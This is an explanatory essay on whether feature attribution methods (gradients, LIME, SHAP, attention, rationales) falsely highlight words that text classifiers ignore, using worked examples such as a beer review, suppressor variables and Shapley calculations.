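# Explanations that highlight words the classifier ignores

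## What does a highlight claim about a classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing to one of several labels, such as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can simply read the reason for a decision from the numbers inside them. Researchers have therefore built tools, called feature attribution methods, that mark the parts of the input that supposedly led to the decision. A feature is a unit of the input that the tool can mark, such as a pixel in an image or a token in a text. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that the model receives. The marked features make up the highlight.

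One such highlight is from a short beer review. The reviewer writes that "simon & the head brewer of brasserie de vines hosted the tasting", mentions green apples and citrus, and says the beer "finishes with a fresh piney hop presence and a mild bitterness". A classifier gave the review one of two labels, and the highlight for that label contains only "the" three times and "a" three times.

Half of that highlight is right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assigned the labels at random, then rewrote the articles in every review so that only those in the second half matched the label. The three "a"s are in the second half, but the three "the"s are in the first, where the choice of article is unrelated to the label, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier ignores them. They infer this from the design of the data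 and an accuracy above 97%, not from a test of this review, so the conclusion is about the classifier's behaviour across reviews.

"The" and "a" are function words, which have a mainly grammatical role. A reader who trusts the highlight will believe that all six highlighted words helped decide the label, but three of them did not.

### How the main methods score words

Gradient methods measure sensitivity: how far the score for a label would move if the input changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, carried the idea over to text. A word enters a neural network as a list of numbers, its embedding. Li and colleagues take the derivative of the label's score $S_c$ with respect to each number in the embedding $e$ and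 keep only its size:

$$\text{saliency} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|$$

Li and colleagues used embeddings of 60 numbers, so each word got 60 scores. Most people want one score per word, which requires choosing a way to combine the 60. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a common method, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. For the sentence "I hate the movie", all three of Li and colleagues' networks had high saliency at "hate", and the most focused one had almost none on the other words.

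LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without any access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the text they want to explain and make many altered copies of it, each with a random selection of words deleted. They run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label. Then they fit a much simpler model $g$ to those results, one that just adds up a fixed weight for every word still present. The fit minimises

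$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on a copy $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a proximity weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original text $x$. A copy that has lost two words therefore counts for more than one that has lost forty. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may carry a weight at some number $K$, because a reader cannot take in hundreds of them. The surviving weights are the explanation. A positive weight means that the word speaks for the label in the simple model, a negative one that it speaks against.

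SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as players who jointly produce the classifier's output, and divide the credit among them with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

In the formula, $F$ is the set of all words in the text, $i$ is the word under study, and $S$ is a subset of the other words. The square bracket contains the classifier's score on the words in $S$ plus word $i$, minus its score on the words in $S$ alone, so it measures how much adding $i$ changes the score. The sum runs over every $S$, including the empty set. The fraction in front is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain as a probability. If the words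 are put in random order, it is the chance that the words before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the words before $i$, $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the words after it, and $|F|!$ orders in total.

Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.2 for "not good". Each word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.2 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is 0.1. "Not" lowers the score by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added after "good", so its value is −0.4. The two values add up to −0.3, which is the change in score from no words to "not good".

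The formula also gives a value of exactly zero to a word that changes none of the scores in the calculation, whichever other words are present. Game theorists call this the dummy axiom. In theory, then, SHAP cannot highlight such a word. In practice, SHAP makes two compromises. Most classifiers cannot process a text with missing features, so Lundberg and Lee replace the score for a subset with an expected score over possible values of the missing features. The number of subsets also doubles with every added word. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, while beer reviews in a widely used collection average 145 words, so users of SHAP normally work with a sample of the subsets.

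Attention weights come from inside the model. Many networks contain an attention layer, which condenses a text of any length into a single vector. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes how this layer usually works. The network computes a vector for each position in the text, and in most designs that vector depends on the neighbouring words as well as the word at that position. A scoring function turns each vector into a number, and the softmax function rescales these numbers into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to one. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the products, and the model predicts from the sum. If the position of "waste" has a weight of 0.4, the vector at that position gets 40% of the total weight.

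The model computes these weights anyway, so they are easy to display as a heat map. Viewers tend to assume that the heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace knew of no formal evaluation of this assumption. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is no "fail-safe indicator" of it.

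With a rationale model there is no separate explaining tool. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, join two networks: a selector, which picks some words from the text, and a classifier, which receives only those words and predicts from them. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Lei and colleagues train both networks together to keep one total cost low:

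$$\text{cost} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1\,(\text{words selected}) + \lambda_2\,(\text{switches between selected and unselected})$$

The middle term penalises long selections, the last penalises scattered words over unbroken phrases, and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of each penalty. The selected words are the rationale, which serves directly as the highlight. The six articles in the beer review are one such rationale, from a version that Zhou and colleagues trained to hit a target length instead. The design guarantees that unselected words never reach the classifier, but the classifier may still ignore some of the selected ones, which could explain the three "the"s.

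These methods measure different things, and even one method can give two answers. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where both inputs are 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the path from a neutral starting point to the actual input, gives each input a credit of ½ if the starting point is (0, 0). If the starting point is (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit. Both answers are valid because they compare the prediction with different alternatives. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heat map should state them.

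Zhou and colleagues argue that some highlights are wrong whichever definition of importance is used. LIME and SHAP define importance differently, they write, but both would give undeniably bad explanations if they highlighted features that the model completely ignores. This requirement leaves many disputes open, such as how to divide credit between two words that only matter together, but it does make highlighting the "the"s in the beer review an error.

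### From scores to marked words

All of these methods except rationale models produce a score for every word. Somebody then has to choose how to turn the scores into a highlight, usually by marking every word above a cut-off or a fixed number $k$ of top-scoring words.

Suppose a classifier labels the five-word review "the beer smelled really awful" as negative, and suppose we know that it used only "really" and "awful". An attribution method returns these scores:

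| Word | Score | Used by the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.03 | no |
| beer | 0.01 | no |
| smelled | 0.01 | no |
| really | 0.35 | yes |
| awful | 0.60 | yes |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the highlight is "really awful", while with $k = 3$ it is "the", "really" and "awful". The method did quite well here, giving "the" one twentieth of the score of "awful", but the fixed $k$ still put "the" in the highlight. If the display uses a single colour, all three words appear equally important to the reader.

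*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) points out that a fixed $k$ can include words that score far below the important ones, or exclude a word that scored almost as high as the last one included. It proposes letting $k$ vary from text to text with the shape of the scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines that approach by marking only words whose scores stand out both from their neighbours and from the text as a whole. It also notes that a large $k$ makes different methods appear to agree more than they do. If every method marks every word, they agree completely, but the highlights don't show which words matter.

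An explanation can highlight an ignored word either because the method gives it a high score or because the selection rule picks it despite a low score. The second can happen with LIME, which selects at most $K$ words, whenever $K$ exceeds the number of words that matter to the classifier.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. These are separate properties, so a highlight can look reasonable even when the words it marks were not the ones most relevant to the decision.

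In the beer review, a highlight on "mild bitterness" would have been plausible but unfaithful. The highlights on the three "a"s are faithful but implausible, and those on the three "the"s are neither faithful nor plausible. The "a"s and "the"s are equally implausible, so a reader can't tell by looking which are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the tool would get better at knowing when to trust the classifier, because highlighted commas look suspicious, even though every highlight is false. Good results in a user study are therefore not evidence that explanations are faithful. People can't judge faithfulness directly either, because they would have to know already how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need an explanation. Jacovi and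 Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but incorrect account of what drove it.

They allow that a method can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. On this view, an ignored word in one highlight out of a thousand would be tolerable, but one in every third highlight would not, so how often the error occurs matters as much as whether it occurs.

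### Two ways to be wrong

A highlight can leave out a word that the classifier used, or mark a word that it did not use. Li and colleagues found an example of the first error. One of their simpler networks correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its saliency was concentrated on "the plot is interesting", with hardly any on "I hate the movie". The network must have relied on the opening clause, since it labelled "though the plot is interesting" as positive when Li and colleagues tested that clause alone. It is harder to tell whether the marks on the second clause were also false, because this form of saliency has no sign and those words may have pushed the network towards a positive label.

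False marks are the error at issue in the beer review and the subject from this point on. The usual way to count them is precision, the share of the marked words that the classifier used. Recall, its counterpart for omissions, is the share of the used words that the highlight marks. Writing $H$ for the marked words and $U$ for the used ones:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|H\cap U|}{|H|}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|H\cap U|}{|U|}$$

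In "the beer smelled really awful", the highlight with $k=3$ has a recall of 2/2 but a precision of 2/3, because one of the three highlighted words is "the". With $k=1$, only "awful" is highlighted, so precision rises to 1 and recall drops to 1/2. Highlighting all five words returns recall to 1 but lowers precision to 2/5. Recall alone is a poor test because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, anyone can get a perfect score by highlighting everything. The rationale for the beer review has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/6.

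When a tool shades words by degree instead of marking each one yes or no, Zhou and colleagues add up the scores, ignoring their signs, and compute the share that falls on features that should have none. In the five-word example, "the", "beer" and "smelled" account for 0.05 of a total of 1.00, or 5%.

Both calculations require $U$, the words that the classifier really used, and nobody knows these for an ordinary classifier on ordinary text. Many studies use human annotations instead. Lei and colleagues report a precision of 96% for rationales about a beer's appearance, against 81% for attention weights, but they count a selected word as correct if it falls in a sentence that human annotators had assigned to appearance. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text collections, likewise compare highlights with passages that people marked as evidence. For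 methods that give scores, they summarise precision and recall over all possible cut-offs, which avoids the arbitrary choice of one $k$. They state that such agreement measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. Precision against human annotations is therefore a different quantity from precision against $U$, and a method can score 96% on the first even if the classifier never used many of the words it selected.

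### Why people want highlights

Developers mostly use highlights to check whether a model relies on something it should not. Zhou and colleagues describe a hospital that trains a network to detect cancer in X-ray images. Some of the images come from a specialised cancer centre, which sees many more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The network can score well by detecting the timestamp. If the developers suspected this, they could compare the network's output on images with and without the timestamp, but they cannot anticipate every such artefact. A saliency map that highlights the corner would alert them to one they had not thought of.

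*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that saliency maps for models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays frequently marked the shoulder region, which has no obvious connection with the disease. The researchers edited images to test whether the models relied on such features. Moving the collarbone region to the top border raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping the laterality markers, the small labels that tell left from right, between images of infected and uninfected patients shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers differed between the image collections and would not have indicated the disease anywhere else.

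Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The highlights looked absurd, but they correctly showed words the classifier used, so the developers could see what to remove from the data.

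A false highlight interferes with this use. The three highlighted "the"s in the beer review look no more absurd than "Posting" did, so a developer who has learned from the newsgroup case would have good reason to take them seriously, search the opening halves of the reviews for a flaw, and try to remove a dependence the classifier does not have.

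## Is a highlighted function word always a mistake?

Function words also turn up in highlights for classifiers trained on unaltered text. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained the language model ModernBERT to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient's stay was longer than the median. Their dataset contained 467 summaries, all of adults with kidney stones. They ran LIME on 20 test cases and collected the ten top-scoring tokens from each. The 20 most frequent of these tokens included underscores, numbers and the words "no", "and" and "Your".

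Miok and colleagues call these tokens non-informative and think they score highly because of their frequency or position, regardless of their meaning. They redrew the chart without symbols, trivial words and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and" that text software often discards). The new chart included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which look much more like medical reasons for a long stay.

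None of this shows that the classifier ignored "no" or "and". The closest thing to a test is a deletion experiment on the same 20 cases. Miok and colleagues deleted the ten tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the classifier's confidence after each deletion. Confidence typically fell sharply with the first one or two deletions and barely changed after the third or fourth, while deleting random tokens lowered it slowly and steadily. Most of the ten tokens therefore had little effect when deleted. But Miok and colleagues do not report which tokens were deleted first, so "no" could have had a large effect in some summaries or little effect in all of them. A token deleted seventh may also have had no effect only because the six before it were already gone.

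In another demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and made 500 copies with random words missing. The classifier still gave 86 copies a probability of a long stay above 0.75. One of these, at 0.778, had lost "chest", "dyspnea" and "troponin" but kept "a", "with" and "for". They don't give the probability for the intact note, so it is hard to say how much the missing words mattered. Still, a classifier that is this confident without much of the medical content could well be using the function words.

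The classifier would have had reasons to use these tokens. "No" reverses a medical finding, as in "no fever". The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a research database whose curators replaced names, dates and other identifying details with underscores, and a longer stay may leave more of those. With only 467 summaries, the classifier could also have learned an accidental pattern in the use of "and" as easily as one in the use of "pain". Miok and colleagues do show that a doctor would learn little from these tokens.

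### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

People call a highlighted word irrelevant in at least four senses, and only two of them make the highlight unfaithful.

In the strictest sense, a classifier ignores a word if changing that word never changes the output, whatever the text. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) came across such a case with punctuation in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*. They trained classifiers to sort utterances from phone calls and meetings by their function in the conversation, such as holding the floor or signalling that one is listening. The simplest classifier used weighted word counts, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, discarded all punctuation. Stripping the punctuation from the transcripts changed this classifier's Macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 averaged over the labels,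 by at most 0.0002.

A word that the model uses can still make no difference to its output on a particular text. The test is whether deleting the word from that text ever changes the output, whichever of the other words are kept. For example, if a classifier takes "not" into account only when "good" is also present, "not" has no effect in "the beer was not cheap". The test has to vary the other words because some of them may have the same effect as the word being tested. If a spam filter reacts to either "prize" or "winner" and a message contains both, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both changes the label.

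Others mean that the feature does not correlate with the label. One can test this by checking whether the mix of labels is the same for every value of the feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their example, the carbohydrates in the breakfast are unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. But an average breakfast of 60 grams adds 24 points to the glucose reading, while diabetes adds 40, so a good model corrects the reading for the breakfast.

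Finally, a word may simply look irrelevant to a person, which researchers can test by asking people who know the task. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) found in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* that the word "problems" counts as evidence for a *positive* product review, which few people would guess.

The table applies all four tests to examples from this section and the last.

| Highlighted feature | Does the model ever use it? | Does it make a difference here? | Does it correlate with the label? | Does it look relevant? | Is the highlight faithful? |
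|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question mark, if the tokenizer discards punctuation | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| "The" in the first half of the beer review | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Carbohydrates at breakfast, in the diabetes test | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Problems", in a positive product review | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

In every row, the highlight is faithful exactly when the feature affects the model's output on that text. A feature the model never uses can't affect its output on any text, so judging a highlight on a single text doesn't require a separate check of whether the model ever uses the feature. Whether the feature correlates with the label or looks sensible has no bearing on whether the highlight is faithful.

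### A feature that says nothing by itself

The breakfast is a suppressor variable, a feature that says nothing about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. The smallest example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two features:

$$x_1 = y + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $d$ is noise that is independent of the label. If $d$ is also +1 or −1, with equal chances, there are four equally likely cases:

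| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, because each value of $x_2$ occurs once with a positive label and once with a negative label. One that sees only $x_1$ can reach at most 75% accuracy, because 2 means positive and −2 means negative, but 0 could be either. The rule $x_1 - x_2$ gets every case right, but it needs $x_2$ to tell apart the two cases in which $x_1$ is 0. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which a suppressor is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it once another feature is known.

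Attribution methods generally assign substantial importance to $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a version of this problem with bell-shaped noise. A gradient method returns the weights in the rule, 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the two features appear equally important. LIME returns roughly the same weights. SHAP in its usual form multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Both averages are 0 here, so in the second row of the table $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores +1, which gives all the credit for a correct prediction to the feature that is unrelated to the label.

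Marking only the top-scoring features does not help, because $x_2$ can get more weight than $x_1$. In the general version, the best rule gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ for every unit of weight on $x_1$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the noise in the two features and $c$ is the correlation between them. If the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as the noise in $x_2$ and the correlation is 0.9, $x_2$ gets 2.7 times as much weight as $x_1$, with the opposite sign.

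A function word could do the same job in a text classifier. Suppose long reviews contain more complaints than short ones, whatever their verdict. The number of "the"s would reflect a review's length but not its verdict, so a classifier could use it to correct its count of complaints for length. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that a watermark printed over an object could play this role in an image.

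### Does an important feature have to correlate with the label?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. Their example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A medical researcher who sees age highlighted will look for a link between age and the disease, but there is none. Similarly, a highlight on an applicant's sex looks the same whether a hiring model is favouring one sex or removing the effect of sex from some other feature.

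Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using a feature" is a clear idea. In the table of four cases, switching the noise $d$ from +1 to −1 while the label stays at +1 changes both features, from 2 and 1 to 0 and −1, but the output stays at +1. In this sense the noise has no influence on the output. But if only $x_2$ changes in the first row, from 1 to −1, and $x_1$ stays at 2, the output rises from 1 to 3. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count a change in the world, which affects both features, or an edit to one number in the input.

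Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of how the model reached its prediction, so the edit is what matters. By that standard, a highlight on $x_2$ is faithful, because the rule $x_1 - x_2$ depends on it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts a feature as important only if the model performs worse without it. The highlight also passes this test, since accuracy drops from 100% to 75% without $x_2$.

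Chen, Janizek and colleagues had already argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the two sides want different things. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index (BMI), but one version of Shapley values still gave it importance, because that version estimates missing features from the known ones and BMI is correlated with features such as waist circumference. A version that ignores such correlations gave BMI no importance. BMI may belong in an explanation of what predicts death, but highlighting it is false as an explanation of what this model did, because the model never received it.

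Chen and colleagues recommend choosing between scores that are true to the model and scores that are true to the data depending on the purpose. For applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of defaulting on a loan, scores that were true to the model worked much better because they identified features that affected its prediction. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, scores that were true to the data found more of the 40. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice.

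Function words show another problem with requiring a correlation. Suppose a collection contains four equally common reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Half of the reviews with "not" are positive, and so are half of those without it, so "not" does not correlate with the label. "Good" and "bad" do not correlate with it either, because each appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. Yet no classifier can get all four right without using "not", and most readers would want to see it highlighted. A method that strictly required correlation could not highlight any word in this collection.

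Haufe, who helped formulate the requirement, now concedes with Martin that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is a label that is the product of two independent features. The example works if the features are +1 or −1, but not with the printed values of 0 and 1, because each feature then correlates with the product. They propose using causal knowledge, and their modified Shapley values give the breakfast no importance for diabetes.

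The choice of standard also affects how researchers grade highlights on text. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) wrote 1,610 sentences in a male, a female and a non-binary version and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Only the gendered words count as correct highlights, since "the", "heart" and "of" are the same in every version. But the classifiers started from BERT, a language model that had already picked up gender stereotypes from other text. If one of them treated "heart" as a sign of a woman, the benchmark would count a highlight on "heart" as wrong, even though it correctly showed a flaw in the classifier. *GECOBench* says that matching the data is only one goal of an explanation, and uses the mismatches to look for such biases.

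Haufe and colleagues are right that readers will misunderstand a highlight on a suppressor. The highlight is still accurate, but it needs a caption. An older method, Pattern, avoids the misunderstanding by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to more complex models. In the four cases above, Pattern gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The 0 is the more useful score for a researcher who studies the disease, but a developer who took it to mean that the model could do without $x_2$ would lose a quarter of the correct predictions.

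Nobody seems to know how common suppressors are in text. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data, while *Scrutinizing XAI* says that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate. Most of the evidence that classifiers use function words concerns a simpler reason, which is that the words themselves help predict the class.

### Classifiers that use small words

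The conversation study by Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam provides some of the most direct evidence. When they gave their simple classifier a tokenizer that kept punctuation, its Macro-F1 rose to 0.360 on phone calls and 0.494 on meetings. Stripping the punctuation then lowered those scores by 0.036 and 0.078. Highlighting a question mark would be a mistake for the version that drops punctuation but could be correct for the version that keeps it, although both learned from the same conversations. A reader couldn't tell from the question mark or the data which version they were looking at.

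They also removed "um", "uh" and "erm" from meeting transcripts and retrained six kinds of classifier. All six got worse, by 0.015 to 0.039. These sounds are good evidence in this task because some of the labels are for speakers who are holding the floor or putting off an answer. In call-centre dialogues, removing the same sounds made practically no difference to the four neural classifiers for which they report a clean comparison. So whether a classifier relies on "um" depends on the conversations it learned from.

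Research on language models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the beginning of a text from a model's internal vectors at a single later token. This worked best at determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst at nouns and adjectives. The model apparently collects information about the earlier text at function words and punctuation marks.

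Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted words from exam questions and measured how many the models still answered correctly. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, fell from 43.0% to 36.5% without stopwords, to 41.9% without punctuation and to 41.5% without articles. The loss from stopwords is hard to interpret, because deleting them all can change what a question means. So they also had a stronger model, GPT-4o, delete only the words and marks it classed as unnecessary to the meaning, and the score still fell to 40.3%. Articles are closer to the beer review case, and removing them had a small effect. It lowered the scores of the four models tested by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on the exam questions, and one model did not get worse on a second test, which involves finding facts in long texts.

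Part of the explanation may be that function words help with grammar. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small language models from scratch on altered versions of Wikipedia. Models trained on natural English did best on a test of grammar, and those trained on text without function words did worst. The models trained on natural English also developed attention heads (components that pass information between positions) that specialise in function words.

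Models vary a lot in how much they depend on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) turned three language models into classifiers that read a few facts and rules and then label a question as true, false or unknown. A typical input is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" All three models were at least 93% accurate. At each layer, or successive stage, of each network, the researchers set the vectors at the periods and the question mark to zero, and in a separate run they zeroed all the other vectors instead. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy collapsed without the punctuation vectors and stayed high with only those vectors. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

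In the GPT-2 experiment, Chauhan and colleagues erased vectors inside the network but left the punctuation in the text. By the later layers, the vector at a question mark contains information from the words before it, and the classifier needs that information. The classifier might give the same answer if the question mark were removed from the text. The experiment does show that a classifier can hold information it needs at the positions of such tokens, but a highlight on a question mark is a claim about the input, so the highlight could still be wrong.

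### "Problems" and "fit"

A highlighted content word can also look like a mistake even though the classifier used it. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews from each of five product categories. The classifiers gave every word a fixed weight, so we know which words they used. "Problems" counted toward a positive review because people write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted toward a negative review of car parts because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

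Qu and colleagues showed words of this kind to 300 people and asked which sentiment each word predicted. They had checked that leaving out any of the words made the classifier significantly worse. The participants who had to rely on intuition were right half of the time, no better than chance. Only half of those who got the sentiment right said an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. People who saw a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word were right much more often, but they found the system more understandable or trustworthy only if they also saw examples or typical phrases.

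Someone who dismisses highlights that look odd would therefore have dismissed many correct ones here. The study deliberately selected odd-looking words, so its results don't measure how often an odd highlight is correct in general.

### What a stopword filter hides

Qu and colleagues removed stopwords from the reviews before training. Any highlight on "the" would certainly be false for their classifiers, because they never received the word. The filter may also have contributed to the strange result for "problems". Most stopword lists include "no" and "any", so the filter probably reduced a phrase like "without any problems" to little more than "problems".

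Miok and colleagues instead removed stopwords from the chart of LIME's results. The classifier's input still included every "no" and "and" in the summaries, up to its limit of 1,024 tokens. The filter made the chart more plausible but did not change how the classifier used those words. Miok and colleagues acknowledge that a word that seems trivial alone may be part of a meaningful phrase. If a classifier labels "not good" as negative and the display hides "not", the reader sees "good" highlighted as the reason for a negative label.

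In the beer review from the last section, a stopword filter would remove the three false highlights on "the" and also the three true ones on "a". Recall would drop from 3/3 to zero, and the reader would have no sign of what the accurate classifier used. The hospital classifier could also rely on tokens that a filter hides. If it did predict long stays from the number of underscores, it would fail on ordinary hospital notes, where the names and dates are still in place. Seeing underscores in the unfiltered chart would give the developers a reason to check for this, but the filtered chart omits them.

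## Why do LIME and SHAP give weight to words that made no difference?

The unfiltered hospital chart includes underscores, but it can't establish whether the classifier used them. This is because LIME, like the form of SHAP that works with any classifier, infers a word's importance only from how the classifier's outputs vary across altered copies of a text. A word can gain weight this way even if removing it would have left the original prediction unchanged.

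### Averaging over altered inputs

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) use a toy model that scores a review from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The model checks the text for three terms in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" or 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7 because it contains "nice". Deleting "good" changes nothing. To find the Shapley values we need only the scores for the two words that can affect the output:

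| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "nice" | 0.7 |
| both | 0.7 |

Averaging each word's effect over the two possible orders gives:

$$\phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.7)=0.3$$

$$\phi_{\text{nice}}=\tfrac12(0.7-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.6)=0.4$$

So "good" gets three sevenths of the credit for a score that does not depend on it. All of that credit comes from the order in which "good" is added first, when the text does not yet contain "nice". LIME would give the same two weights if its copies covered every combination of words equally often and every copy counted equally.

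A second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", scores 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very". A tool that highlights the two words with the highest values would mark "good" and "nice" but not "very". Yet deleting "nice" would leave the score at 0.9, while deleting "very" would lower it to 0.7.

Camburu and colleagues do not consider these values a malfunction, because SHAP describes how the model behaves on average over a neighbourhood of similar inputs, and "good" matters in some of them. If the reviewer had left out "nice", the model would have relied on "good" and returned 0.6. Other methods look for a small set of words that yields almost the same prediction alone, which would be "nice" for the first review and "very good" for the second. Studies that rank the two kinds of method against each other are therefore comparing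 different kinds of explanation. Camburu (2020) adds in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that neither kind of method is explicit about which kind of explanation it gives, and that sometimes even both explanations together leave out part of how the model decided.

The deletion test in the previous section supports SHAP here. Once "nice" is gone, deleting "good" lowers the score from 0.6 to 0, so "good" can make a difference in this text. The model seems to ignore "good" because its rules stop at "nice". Another program could check for all three phrases every time, including "good", and return the highest score it found. Its output would be identical on every text, so methods that work only from outputs can't distinguish the two programs.

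The defence holds for the numbers but is weaker for a highlight, because a reader who sees "good" marked in this review will take it as a reason for this score, and the display doesn't show that other reviews are involved. A word's weight also depends on which neighbourhood the method uses, and Camburu and colleagues note that nobody knows which is best. Many of the altered copies are texts that no reviewer would write, so a word may get weight for behaviour that the classifier never shows in practice.

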